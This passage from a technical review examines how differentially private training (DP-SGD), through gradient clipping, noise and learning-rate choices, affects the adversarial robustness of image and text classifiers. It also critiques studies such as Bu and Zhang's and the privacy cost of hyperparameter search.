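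Random variation between training runs could account for some of these differences. Once a network classifies most digits correctly, few examples should still have gradient norms above 10, so clipping at C = 10 may have changed almost nothing. In that case, the C = 10 run was nearly a repeat of ordinary training, and the gap between 1.20 and 1.38 on the custom architecture would be mostly chance. The close agreement between the C = 1 and C = 10 results within each architecture suggests a real effect, but only repeated runs could confirm it.

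Bu and Zhang also found that clipping without noise could leave a model at least as robust as ordinary training does, although their evidence comes from a linear model.

### Noise at different clipping norms

The next table lists the Carlini–Wagner distances for all the clipped networks in the main 2021 experiments, ordered by the standard deviation of the noise, σC.

| σC | σ | C | LeNet | Custom |
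|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| 3.9 | 1.3 | 3 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 6.5 | 1.3 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

At C = 10, raising σ from 0 to 3 reduced LeNet's distance from 1.12 to 0.15. At C = 1, the same change in σ reduced it only from 1.11 to 1.01.

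Noise causes most of the loss of robustness in the custom network. Without noise, raising C from 1 to 10 left the network's distance almost unchanged, at 1.41 and 1.38. At σ = 1.3, the same increase in C cut the distance from 1.37 to 0.45, so looser clipping alone cannot explain the drop.

The distance falls at almost every step down the table, whether the extra noise comes from a larger σ or a larger C. The order is similar under the Boundary Attack. Within a distance of 1, this attack fooled the custom network on 17% to 20% of images when the network was trained without noise, 22% to 27% when σC was between 1.3 and 3.9, 51% at 6.5, and at least 87% at 13 and above.

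A network can be both more private and more robust than another. On both architectures, the network with σ = 3 and C = 1 was more robust than the one with σ = 1.3 and C = 10, even though its privacy budget was much smaller.

Some results do not fit this order. The custom network was slightly more robust to both attacks at σC = 30 than at 20, which may be due to chance. The three networks with masked gradients (σC between 10 and 14) also had larger Carlini–Wagner distances than this order would predict, but that attack was unreliable on them.

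The Carlini–Wagner result for LeNet at σC = 30 also helps explain why the Boundary Attack found no adversarial example within a distance of 2 for about 8% of images. If those images were that robust, they alone would raise the average distance above 0.15, so the Boundary Attack probably got stuck on at least some of them.

Xu and Chen varied the noise at a fixed clipping norm, using synthetic data, a two-layer network and 450 training examples. Test loss generally rose with the noise, and loss under PGD attack rose for some classes and subgroups. The higher loss under attack is weaker evidence of lost robustness, since it can result from the network getting worse on clean inputs.

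### How noise accumulates in the weights

By the earlier estimate, the noise that builds up on each weight over T steps has standard deviation ησC√T / B. This is proportional to σC, which could explain why that product matters so much. With the 2021 settings (η = 0.05, B = 250, T = 12,000), the standard deviation is 0.022 × σC. That is about 0.03 at σ = 1.3 and C = 1, and about 0.66 at σ = 3 and C = 10.

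For comparison, TensorFlow by default draws a layer's initial weights with variance 2/(connections in + connections out). The standard deviation is between 0.04 and 0.06 for the custom network's two convolutional layers and first dense layer. The accumulated noise is smaller than these initial weights at the lowest noise level and more than ten times as large at the highest.

The size of the noise relative to the initial weights does not predict which architecture is more vulnerable. At σC = 13, the custom network was much easier to fool than LeNet, even though the noise was larger relative to the initial weights in LeNet's first dense layer. That layer has 7,744 inputs, so its initial weights are only about 0.016.

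The estimate assumes plain SGD. Momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each update into later steps, would make the accumulated noise about ten times as large. The estimate also assumes that the gradients do not pull the weights back. If the loss has curvature 0.1 along some direction in weight space, each step removes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of the displacement, and the noise levels off at about ten times its size in one step instead of growing to 110 times. At σC = 30, its standard deviation in that direction would be 0.06 instead of 0.66.

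Noise therefore accumulates most freely in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss, but an attacker may still be able to exploit those directions. Consider a fully connected network with 100 corner pixels that are black (value 0) in every training image. The weights on those pixels receive no gradient from the data, so only noise changes them. They have no effect on a normal digit. But if an attacker could raise or lower each pixel by 0.1 to match the sign of its weight, a unit's input would shift by about 0.1 × 100 × 0.52 = 5.2, where 0.52 is the average size of a weight with standard deviation 0.66. At σC = 1.3, the shift would be only 0.23.

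Pixel limits would roughly halve both figures, because the attacker could not make a black pixel darker. Convolutional networks also share weights across the image, so they do not have separate weights for each corner pixel. The example shows how noise can create a weakness that clean accuracy does not reveal, but establishing that this happened in the 2021 networks would require measuring their trained weights.

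### Growing activations

Noise could also act through a network's activations. Papernot and colleagues tracked the length of the first layer's activation vector on MNIST test images during training. In a ReLU network, the vector became about three times as long under DP-SGD as under ordinary training. When they replaced ReLU with tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1, the vector under DP-SGD was about as long as in the ReLU network trained without DP-SGD.

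Larger activations produce larger weight gradients, so clipping removes more of each gradient while the noise stays the same size. Tanh belongs to a family of bounded functions that the paper calls tempered sigmoids,

φ(x) = s/(1 + e^(−Tx)) − o,

where s sets the output range, T the steepness and o the offset. Tanh is the case s = 2, T = 2 and o = 1. With these functions, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.1% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 2.7 and from 61.6% to 66.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 7.53. Without privacy, tanh and ReLU performed almost equally well on Fashion-MNIST, so the benefit seems specific to private training.

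The link to adversarial robustness is a conjecture, because these experiments measured only accuracy. Bounded activations limit how far a change to the image can move each unit, but large weights in later layers could amplify that movement. Tanh could also make gradient attacks misleading, because its slope is only about 0.0002 at an input of 5, so units with large inputs pass almost no gradient back to the pixels. Testing the link to robustness would therefore need an attack that does not use gradients.

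### Incomplete convergence

Incomplete training is another possible cause, since it can leave large input gradients at test images. The evidence is mixed, because better convergence does not reliably improve certified robustness. The DP-SGD variant that Wu and colleagues tested for its better convergence raised certified accuracy on MNIST at all three smoothing levels, from 88.3% to 88.5%, 50.0% to 55.9%, and 10.4% to 20.0%, but lowered it on Fashion-MNIST.

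Testing one private network repeatedly during training would help separate incomplete convergence from accumulated noise. Robustness should improve with more steps if incomplete convergence is the main problem, but eventually decline if accumulated noise is, because the noise keeps growing after the network has learned most of its examples. The networks with masked gradients trained for 20, 40 and 50 epochs, but their clipping norms also differed, so they do not provide this test.

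### Loss of rare examples

Clipping affects unusual examples most, because they tend to have long gradients. Wu and colleagues attributed the very large input gradients that private networks had at some test images to this effect. Their variant gives difficult examples more weight, so its mixed results are also evidence about whether learning those examples better would improve robustness. Xu and Chen likewise found that the MNIST digits their private network misclassified were more often poorly written, but this finding is about clean accuracy.

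In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) examined how private training affects examples with different memorisation scores. An example's score is the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability when it was left out of training. Unusual examples tend to have high scores. On CIFAR-100, DP-SGD with σ = 0.05 and C = 10 reduced overall accuracy from 70.14% to 54.13%, and examples with low scores lost more accuracy than those with high scores. That seems to contradict the rare-example explanation, although Luo and Li later attribute the loss mainly to examples with scores above zero.

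High-scoring examples may have lost less accuracy because they had little to lose. An example with a score of 0.9 has at most a 10% chance of being classified correctly when it is left out of training, and the term "test accuracy" suggests that Luo and Li measured accuracy on such left-out examples. Their result also concerns accuracy rather than robustness.

Luo and Li measured robustness when they combined DP-SGD with adversarial training, but did not break it down by memorisation score. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 81.34% to 38.64% and robust accuracy from 35.96% to 23.94%. The share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack rose from 44% to 62%, so the lower robust accuracy does not show that the remaining correct predictions were easier to change.

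Other research gives further reason to doubt that losing rare examples explains the vulnerability. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unusual but valid examples from mislabelled ones. It reports earlier findings that memorising the valid ones improves clean accuracy but barely affects adversarial robustness, while memorising the mislabelled ones reduces robustness. If this holds for private training, suppressing valid rare examples should reduce accuracy more than robustness, and suppressing mislabelled ones might improve robustness.

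The noise-free networks from 2021 allow a more direct comparison, because clipping could suppress rare examples in them without any effect from noise. With clipping at C = 1, LeNet could be fooled on more images within a distance of 1 but on fewer within a distance of 2. This would be expected if clipping left some unusual images poorly learned while making typical ones more robust. The custom network showed no clear increase in easily fooled images, so the explanation does not hold for both architectures.

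## Private models tuned for robustness on pre-trained features

The attack studies of 2020 and 2021 trained private and ordinary networks at the same learning rate and did not look for the settings that would make either kind most robust. Bu and Zhang (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2023) argue that poor settings explain much of the vulnerability those studies found. They analyze a linear model mathematically and run experiments on image classifiers. The most important experiments use features learned from public data.

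### A private linear layer on frozen features

Bu and Zhang used SimCLRv2, an image network pre-trained without labels on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They kept the network frozen, used it to extract features from each CIFAR-10 image, and trained only a final linear layer on those features. They trained the private models with DP-SGD and the ordinary ones with SGD. Both used a batch size of 1,024 and momentum of 0.9, and the private models had δ = 10⁻⁵.

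Only the linear layer learns from CIFAR-10, so only its gradients need clipping and noise. This makes the private model much more accurate. At ε = 2, it reached about 93% clean accuracy, compared with 67% for the CIFAR-10 network that Abadi and colleagues trained with the same privacy budget in 2016. The ordinary model reached 94.55%.

The attacks still change the pixels, using gradients computed through the whole frozen network. Since the private and ordinary models share that network, any difference in their robustness must come from the last layer's weights.

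### Accuracy and robustness at different learning rates

The next table shows how the learning rate η affected accuracy on clean images and on images attacked with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The private models have ε = 2. For this experiment, Bu and Zhang used automatic clipping, which rescales every example's gradient to the same length, so they only had to choose the learning rate.

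| Private η | Clean | Robust | Ordinary η | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 83.42% | 73.40% | 0.031 | 94.23% | 79.32% |
| 0.004 | 84.36% | 75.45% | 0.0625 | 94.31% | 79.57% |
| 0.008 | 87.33% | 78.92% | 0.125 | 94.38% | 74.18% |
| 0.016 | 89.45% | 81.03% | 0.25 | 94.46% | 66.20% |
| 0.031 | 90.76% | 80.96% | 0.5 | 94.60% | 55.87% |
| 0.0625 | 91.76% | 78.87% | 1 | 94.39% | 46.00% |
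| 0.125 | 92.50% | 72.77% | 2 | 94.21% | 41.75% |
| 0.25 | 92.54% | 58.29% | 4 | 93.84% | 45.21% |
| 0.5 | 92.70% | 26.97% | 8 | 93.77% | 46.55% |

The private model was most robust at a learning rate of 0.016. Increasing the rate to 0.5 raised clean accuracy by three percentage points but lowered robust accuracy by 54. Between rates of 0.125 and 0.5, robust accuracy fell from 72.77% to 26.97% while clean accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. A developer who picked the rate with the highest clean accuracy would choose the least robust private model in the table.

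The ordinary model's robustness also fell at high learning rates, from 79.57% to 41.75%. Privacy noise cannot be the only cause, since this model was trained without it. A high learning rate may lead the last layer to rely on finer features that separate a few more training images but change easily when the pixels do.

### Tuned for accuracy or for robustness

For their main comparison, Bu and Zhang trained each kind of model with two groups of settings. One group, from Tramèr and Boneh (2020), gives high clean accuracy. The other came from a grid search over the learning rate and the clipping norm C for the highest robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255. Bu and Zhang also tried adversarial training at that radius. The table shows accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, with ε = 2 for the private models.

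| Tuned for | Model | Clean | γ = 2/255 | γ = 4/255 | γ = 8/255 | γ = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ordinary | 94.55% | 59.56% | 15.99% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Accuracy | Private | 92.87% | 33.21% | 0.16% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Robustness | Ordinary | 94.29% | 79.79% | 53.56% | 8.14% | 0.00% |
| Robustness | Private | 89.69% | 81.05% | 68.85% | 39.63% | 1.20% |
| Robustness, with adversarial training | Ordinary | 93.42% | 89.07% | 83.07% | 66.99% | 20.67% |
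| Robustness, with adversarial training | Private | 90.46% | 83.83% | 75.56% | 53.61% | 8.05% |

The results at 4/255 support both sides of the dispute. With settings chosen for accuracy, the attack left the ordinary model with 15.99% accuracy and the private one with almost none, the pattern earlier studies reported. When the settings were chosen for robustness instead, the private model kept 68.85% and the ordinary one 53.56%. A model trained with a privacy budget of 2 therefore need not be fragile, but a developer who tunes for accuracy, as most do, may well end up with a fragile one.

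These results do not contradict the original claim. Tursynbek and colleagues wrote only that differential privacy reduces robustness "under some settings".

The private model could be made robust here, but it lost more accuracy than the ordinary model did. Moving from the accurate settings to the robust ones lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points for the private model and 0.3 points for the ordinary one.

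The private model's advantage was only 1.3 points at a radius of 2/255, which was used for the grid search, and 15 points at 4/255, for which the models were not tuned. At γ = 2/255, the ordinary model was about equally robust with learning rates of 0.031 and 0.0625, and a lower rate might have made it more robust to a stronger attack. A separate search at 4/255 would show how much of the 15-point advantage remains.

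The ℓ2 results follow the same pattern. At a radius of 0.5, the accurate settings gave 12.76% for the private model and 35.95% for the ordinary one, while the robust settings gave 71.99% and 63.32%.

### Why the learning rate and clipping norm act together

If the noise multiplier is fixed and the clipping norm C is small enough that every gradient is clipped, the whole DP-SGD update, including the noise, is proportional to C times the learning rate η. Halving C then has the same effect as halving η. The good settings in the grid search therefore lay along a diagonal, with higher learning rates at smaller clipping norms. Small departures from that diagonal could sharply reduce robustness while clean accuracy stayed similar.

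This pattern does not hold for every optimiser. DP-RMSprop and DP-Adam divide each update by a running measure of recent gradient size. If clipping is tight, C multiplies both the gradient and that measure, so it cancels:

ηCĝ / √(C²v̂) = ηĝ / √v̂,

where ĝ is the noisy gradient for C = 1 and v̂ is the running average of its square. The learning rate then has to be right by itself.

Bu and Zhang recommend small clipping norms (C) and large learning rates (η), but the product of the two was small in their most robust models. The accurate settings were η = 4 and C = 0.1, a product of 0.4. The robust settings were η = 0.5 and C = 0.0625 at ε = 4, and η = 0.125 and C = 0.25 at ε = 8. Both have a product of about 0.03, roughly one-thirteenth of that for the accurate settings.

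For ε = 2, the paper gives two different robust settings for what appears to be the same model, since both have a clean accuracy of 89.69%. The ℓ∞ results list η = 4 and C = 0.0625, a product of 0.25, while the ℓ2 results list η = 0.0625 and C = 0.25, a product of 0.016. The ℓ∞ settings are probably a misprint, and copying them might produce a fragile model. Another private model with a product of 0.25 and the same privacy budget kept only 1.61% accuracy at 4/255, whereas robustness peaked at a product of 0.016 in the learning-rate experiment.

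#### The part played by noise

Comparing privacy budgets at fixed settings helps to separate the noise from the learning rate. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255.

| Privacy budget ε | Accurate settings | Robust settings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 68.85% |
| 4 | 9.69% | 70.21% |
| 8 | 28.09% | 71.08% |

The settings tuned for accuracy were the same at all three privacy budgets, so only the noise differed between those models. More noise made them much less robust. With the settings tuned for robustness, the privacy budget had little effect on robustness.

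The way noise accumulates could explain this. When ηC is small, the weights are still moving towards a good solution when training ends. The useful parts of the updates add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. When ηC is large, the model soon fits most examples and the useful part stops growing, but every step still adds noise. Noise then makes up a larger share of the final weights, and an attacker can exploit it even if it does little harm on ordinary images.

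The same reasoning applies to the networks that Boenisch and colleagues attacked in 2021. The researchers kept the learning rate η at 0.05 while raising the clipping norm C from 1 to 10, which multiplied the noise in each update by ten. Lowering η to 0.005 would have returned the noise at C = 10 to its level at C = 1. No published experiment appears to have tried this, so it is unclear whether those networks were fragile because of their clipping norm or because their learning rate did not suit it.

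#### How much the choice of accurate settings matters

Bu and Zhang also searched for the most accurate settings themselves instead of using published ones. Under attack at 4/255, the resulting private models had accuracies of 1.61%, 5.27% and 4.29% at ε = 2, 4 and 8, compared with 12.00% for the ordinary model. With the published settings, the private model at ε = 8 had instead beaten the ordinary one, 28.09% to 15.99%. Yet the two private models at ε = 8 differed in clean accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

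(Several clean accuracies in the table of searched models are identical to those of models trained with other settings, so some of them may be copying errors.)

Many hyperparameter settings give nearly the same clean accuracy but widely different robustness. A study that tunes for accuracy and tests only one of these settings could therefore find, largely by chance, that private training harms or helps robustness.

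### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Bu and Zhang attacked the robustly tuned models with FGSM, PGD, APGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), an early multi-step version of FGSM. With a perturbation size of 4/255 and a privacy budget of ε = 2, the private model kept 69.73% accuracy under FGSM and 68.85% under each of the other three attacks. The ordinary model kept 56.24% under FGSM and 53.56% under each of the others. All four attacks follow the input gradient, so their similar results cannot rule out gradient masking.

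Some evidence counts against masking. Multi-step attacks did more damage than FGSM, as expected without masking. More importantly, the private model's accuracy kept falling as the radius grew, to 39.63% at 8/255 and 1.20% at 16/255, whereas the accuracy of the masked networks of 2021 levelled off well above zero. Noise also cannot have disabled units inside this network, because DP-SGD never changed the frozen layers.

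The ℓ2 results for the private model tuned for accuracy are less reassuring. PGD reduced its accuracy to 9.49% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, but to 0.16% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by up to 4/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of at most 4/255 × √3,072 = 0.87. If both attacks acted on images of this size, the ℓ2 attack could have made any change the ℓ∞ attack made, so it must have missed adversarial examples for at least 9% of the test images.

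This failure made a fragile model look slightly better than it was. It does not affect the main comparison, but it shows that PGD can fail on models of this kind. The robustly tuned models show no such contradiction, though a smaller failure could go unnoticed. The ordinary model's slight recovery at learning rates above 2 might also be an attack failure, since high rates tend to produce large scores.

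The listed PGD step size is 0.1, more than six times the radius of 4/255 if both use the same units. Each step would then push nearly every pixel to the limit of its permitted range, and the attack could not make finer adjustments. APGD, which chooses its own step size, gave the same accuracy to within 0.02 points, so a coarse step probably did not inflate the results. Running Square Attack or the Boundary Attack on the robustly tuned models would be a better check.

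### The claim of Pareto optimality

A model is Pareto optimal within a group if no other model in the group beats it on both clean and robust accuracy. Bu and Zhang claim that private models can be Pareto optimal, meaning that any ordinary model with higher clean accuracy must be less robust. If so, the private model trades some clean accuracy for robustness that ordinary training does not provide.

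The learning-rate experiment gives limited support. At a radius of 2/255, the ordinary model with η = 0.0625 had 94.31% clean and 79.57% robust accuracy. It beat seven of the nine private models on both measures. Only the private models with learning rates of 0.016 and 0.031 were more robust, by about 1.4 percentage points. Bu and Zhang's larger search also found a private model slightly more robust than the best ordinary one, with 91.27% clean and 80.20% robust accuracy.

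For a broader test, they plotted clean and robust accuracy at different stages of training for the SimCLRv2 models, at ε = 8 and a radius of 4/255. They also did so for a small convolutional network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, using a design from Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues' work on bounded activations. In each case, they report that no non-private model had both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than every private model.

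The small network had no pre-training and all its layers were trained privately, which suggests that the result does not depend entirely on frozen public features. The plots also include partly trained ordinary models, which provide a limited test of whether ordinary training could reach the same robustness by giving up some accuracy.

However, the observation as worded is weaker than the claim. Pareto optimality requires at least one private model that no ordinary model beats. The observation is only that no single ordinary model beats every private one, which could be true even if each private model were beaten by a different ordinary model.

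The claim also leaves out adversarial training. An ordinary model trained adversarially had 93.42% clean accuracy and 83.07% robust accuracy at 4/255, beating the robustly tuned private model on both. Adversarial training also helped the private model, but it remained 7.5 points behind the ordinary one. In these results, private training was still a disadvantage for a developer willing to train for resistance to ℓ∞ attacks.

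Under ℓ2 attack, the difference largely disappeared. At a radius of 0.5, adversarially trained models had 70.54% accuracy with privacy and 71.22% without it, while the private model that relied on settings alone had 71.99%. Bu and Zhang's benchmark, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was close at 70.17%. In the ℓ∞ comparison, a ResNet-50 trained for a radius of 8/255 reached 53.49% at that radius, compared with 39.63% for the private model.

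### Networks with more trainable layers

The linear-layer experiments provide little evidence about networks in which noise enters every layer. Bu and Zhang's MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, which had no frozen layers, were often more robust when trained privately than when trained ordinarily. But both versions used settings chosen for clean accuracy, so the comparison does not show how robust either could be if tuned for robustness.

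On CelebA, they trained all layers of a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, both pre-trained on ImageNet. They used DP-RMSprop with η = 0.0002 and C = 0.1 for five epochs, and say they did not search carefully for the most robust settings. The non-private ResNet-18 was more accurate than the private ones under ℓ2 attack, and every ResNet-18 had close to zero accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. Under the same ℓ∞ attack at 2/255, the private transformers had accuracies of 1.42%, 2.02% and 10.35% at ε = 2, 4 and 8, compared with 0.08% for the non-private one. The result at ε = 8 favours privacy, but all four transformers were wrong on about 90% of images or more.

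Image size explains much of the contrast between the norms. A CelebA image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 3.0, twelve times the 0.25 allowed in the ℓ2 test. A smaller ℓ∞ radius would have left enough correct answers for a comparison. Bu and Zhang note that these networks were far more vulnerable than the linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, but the larger images may partly explain that difference too.

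Careful tuning might still make large, fully trained private networks more robust than ordinary ones. The published CelebA figures do not test this, and the ResNet-18 results suggest that private networks are less robust at the settings used.

### The privacy cost of choosing settings

Bu and Zhang describe models with different learning rates and clipping norms as "equally private". This is correct for two models that are each trained once, because neither setting is used in the privacy calculation. But a grid search trains many models on the same data, and the choice of the best one can itself reveal information about that data.

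In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a linear classifier on 40 points and recorded its accuracy at different values of a setting that controls how heavily training penalises errors. Without outliers, raising the setting only lowered accuracy. After they added eight outliers, accuracy peaked at a value of around 8. Someone who saw only the chosen value could therefore guess whether the outliers were in the data. The tuning in this example was not differentially private, and Papernot and Steinke describe settings as a narrow channel for leaks.

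If a search tries nine learning rates, each in a private run at ε = 2, adding up the budgets bounds the total ε at 18. Papernot and Steinke show that this bound cannot be improved in general for a fixed number of runs.

A better method is to draw the number of runs at random, pick settings at random for each run, and release only the best model. An observer then cannot tell how many attempts it took to find that model. Liu and Talwar showed that, for algorithms with δ = 0, this can limit the total privacy loss to 3ε. Papernot and Steinke later reduced it to 2ε by drawing the number of runs from a different distribution, and extended the analysis to algorithms such as DP-SGD.

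If each run has ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and its privacy loss is treated as that of a single release with Gaussian noise, their formula gives a total ε of about 3.2 for an average of ten runs. If the number of runs were fixed at ten in advance, the total would be about 6.9 under similarly tight accounting, or 20 by simple addition. Measuring each model's robustness on separate test data does not increase the privacy loss for the training records, but measuring it on the training data would.

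The ε = 2 that Bu and Zhang report covers one training run, not the search that found its settings. The search does not make their robust models less private than accurate ones found by a search of the same size, and CIFAR-10 is public, so nobody's privacy was at risk. A hospital that repeated the search on patient records and reported ε = 2 would overstate its privacy protection. Automatic clipping would reduce the privacy loss from the search, since it leaves one setting to search instead of two. Choosing settings on similar public data would avoid that loss, provided the settings also worked on the private data.

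*DC-SGD* (2025), which presents a method for adjusting the clipping norm during training, notes that most existing work on private training ignores the privacy loss from hyperparameter tuning. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) makes a similar point, but also finds that the loss can be lower for DP-SGD than the general bounds suggest. Searching on a random subset of the data, as proposed in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (2023), can also reduce this loss.

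*The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection* (Mohapatra, Sasy et al., 2022) calls a selection procedure honest if the overall privacy budget includes the tuning. It found that standard ways of adding up privacy losses often worked better than more advanced ones. None of these papers measures adversarial robustness, so it is still unknown how robust a private model can be under an honest budget.

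### Text, speech and medical data

Bu and Zhang named language models as a subject for future work, but few researchers have since attacked privately trained language models with altered inputs. Most tests of these models measure resistance to privacy attacks. *PrivLM-Bench* (2023) describes private tuning as robust because it resisted attempts to identify the fine-tuning data, and *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) examines the same kind of attack. Neither result shows whether a small change to the input can cause a model to make an error.

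In a recent exception, *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model*, Sardar, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to classify table records written out as text, such as "age: 35 occupation: Sales". The tasks were to predict income from 48,842 census records and deaths in hospital from about 430,000 admissions. They used DP-SGD on all 435 million weights of DeBERTa-V3-Large. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, they froze the original weights and privately trained small added matrices. They trained each model without privacy and at nine privacy budgets from ε = 1 to ε = 50.

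The main attacks replace values in a record with other plausible ones, using the model's confidence scores to choose among them, with at most 500 queries. The tests also included PGD and HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only predicted labels. Of these attacks, only PGD needs the model's gradients, so gradient masking would not affect most of the tests.

Sardar and colleagues propose that privacy noise shifts a model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the text, away from fields that matter for the task. They measured this shift by comparing each private model with the ordinary one, and report that it correlates with vulnerability. On census records, an attacker needed an average of 182 queries when targeting the fields with the largest shifts and 356 when choosing fields at random. On hospital records, the averages were 241 and 431.

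The attack results suggest that an attacker can use the shifts, but the correlation is weaker evidence about the cause of the vulnerability. Two quantities that both change steadily with ε will correlate across privacy budgets even if neither affects the other. Sardar and colleagues therefore also compared the shift with attack success for individual records.

They attribute the vulnerability to noise smoothing the decision boundary, and cite Tursynbek and colleagues for this. But Tursynbek and colleagues concluded the opposite, that private boundaries are more curved.

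Sardar and colleagues also used the same learning rate (0.00002) and clipping norm (C = 1) for every privacy budget, a limitation that Bu and Zhang identified in earlier work. They used AdamW, which adapts its step sizes, so the clipping norm may have mattered little, but the learning rate could matter a great deal. The experiment therefore tests the effect of more noise at only one learning rate, and a different rate might have produced more robust private models.

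Low accuracy makes the results at small privacy budgets harder to interpret. On the census task, DeBERTa scored 72.0% at ε = 1 and 87.5% without privacy. Only 24.1% of the records have the higher income, so always predicting the lower one would score 75.9%. The training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which can lower overall accuracy, but a model with accuracy this low may be easy to attack simply because it has learned little.

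*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, published up to March 2025, of scans, health records, genetic data and recordings of disordered speech. The attacks in its summary all target privacy, for example by identifying training records or reconstructing patients' images. The summary includes no tests of whether altered inputs can change a diagnosis. In a rare example of such a test, Usynin and colleagues (2022) found that private networks for chest X-rays were usually about as robust as ordinary ones.

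No one appears to have published a comparable attack on a speech model trained with DP-SGD, so it remains an open question whether such models are easier to fool with altered recordings. Mohammadi and colleagues report that private training at ε = 0.9 lowered accuracy on disordered speech from 99.1% to 88.3%, a larger drop than in many imaging tasks.

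## A linear model in which clipping makes private training more robust

Besides running experiments, Bu and Zhang analysed a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. They proved that a private version of it can be more robust than the most accurate version, and they attributed the advantage to gradient clipping. Their robustness calculations are mostly correct, but their explanation of how private training arrives at the robust classifier is much weaker.

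### Two classes and one trained number

The data come from two equally common classes, and every example has d features. Each feature is Gaussian, with mean θ and standard deviation Ks in the positive class and mean −θ and standard deviation s in the negative class. K is greater than 1, so the positive class is more spread out.

The classifier adds an intercept b to the sum of the features and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. All the weights stay at 1, and training adjusts only b. Lowering b moves the decision boundary away from the narrow negative class and towards the wide positive one.

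An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of γ can shift every feature by γ, which moves the sum by dγ. The effect is the same as moving both class centres closer to zero by γ per feature. The error under attack is therefore

R_γ(b) = ½ Φ((b − d(θ − γ)) / (s√d)) + ½ Φ(−(b + d(θ − γ)) / (Ks√d)),

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The first term comes from the negative class and the second from the positive class. Setting γ = 0 gives the clean error.

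### The best intercept for each attack radius

Raising b slightly causes more errors in the negative class and fewer in the positive class. At the best intercept, these two changes cancel, which leads to a quadratic equation in b:

(K² − 1)b² − 2d(K² + 1)(θ − γ)b + d²(K² − 1)(θ − γ)² − 2dK²s² ln K = 0.

The smaller root is the best intercept, b_γ:

b_γ = d(θ − γ)(K² + 1)/(K² − 1) − K √(4d²(θ − γ)²/(K² − 1)² + 2ds² ln K/(K² − 1)).

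This example uses K = 4, s = 0.2, θ = 1 and two features. Without an attack, the equation becomes 15b² − 68b + 56.45 = 0, with roots 1.09 and 3.44. The best clean intercept, b₀, is 1.09, because at 3.44 the classifier labels almost everything positive and its error is at a maximum. For γ = 0.1, the best intercept is 0.96. The table also includes 1.00, which lies between 0.96 and 1.09.

| Intercept b | Clean error | Narrow class, γ = 0.1 | Wide class, γ = 0.1 | Average, γ = 0.1 |
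|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 0.19% | 0.63% | 0.53% | 0.58% |
| 1.00 | 0.21% | 0.23% | 0.67% | 0.45% |
| 0.96 | 0.23% | 0.16% | 0.73% | 0.44% |

Moving from the best clean intercept to the best one for γ = 0.1 removes about a quarter of the errors under attack and adds a few on clean inputs. The attack shifts the sum of the features by 0.2, which is 0.71 standard deviations for the narrow class but 0.18 for the wide one, so the best boundary under attack is farther from the narrow class. If the classes had the same spread, the best intercept would be zero with or without an attack, and this advantage would disappear.

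The model comes from *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which uses it to explain why adversarial training favours some classes over others. The paper also found a similar imbalance in a deep network on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised the clean error from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 gives the formula for b_γ and states that a classifier with equal weights and this intercept minimises the error under attack among all linear classifiers. The intercept b_γ falls steadily as γ grows.

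By Theorem 2, any private classifier with an intercept below b₀ is the most robust of all linear classifiers at some attack radius. This is because the best intercept b_γ falls continuously from b₀, without a lower limit, as the attack radius γ grows, so it passes through every smaller value. In a simulation with ε = 15, Bu and Zhang obtained a private intercept close to the best one for γ = 0.075, which is 1.00 in the two-feature example.

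Theorem 3 instead fixes the attack radius and requires two conditions. The private intercept must lie between b_γ and b₀, and the data must satisfy

γ(K² + 1)/(2K) < |θ − γ| + |θ|.

The private classifier then makes fewer errors under attack than the most accurate classifier. Any intercept with a lower clean error has a higher error under attack, so the private classifier is Pareto optimal among classifiers with these weights. In the example, the condition on the data holds for every γ below 0.64. An intercept of 1.00 meets both conditions at γ = 0.1. All three theorems also apply to ℓ2 attacks if γ/√d replaces γ.

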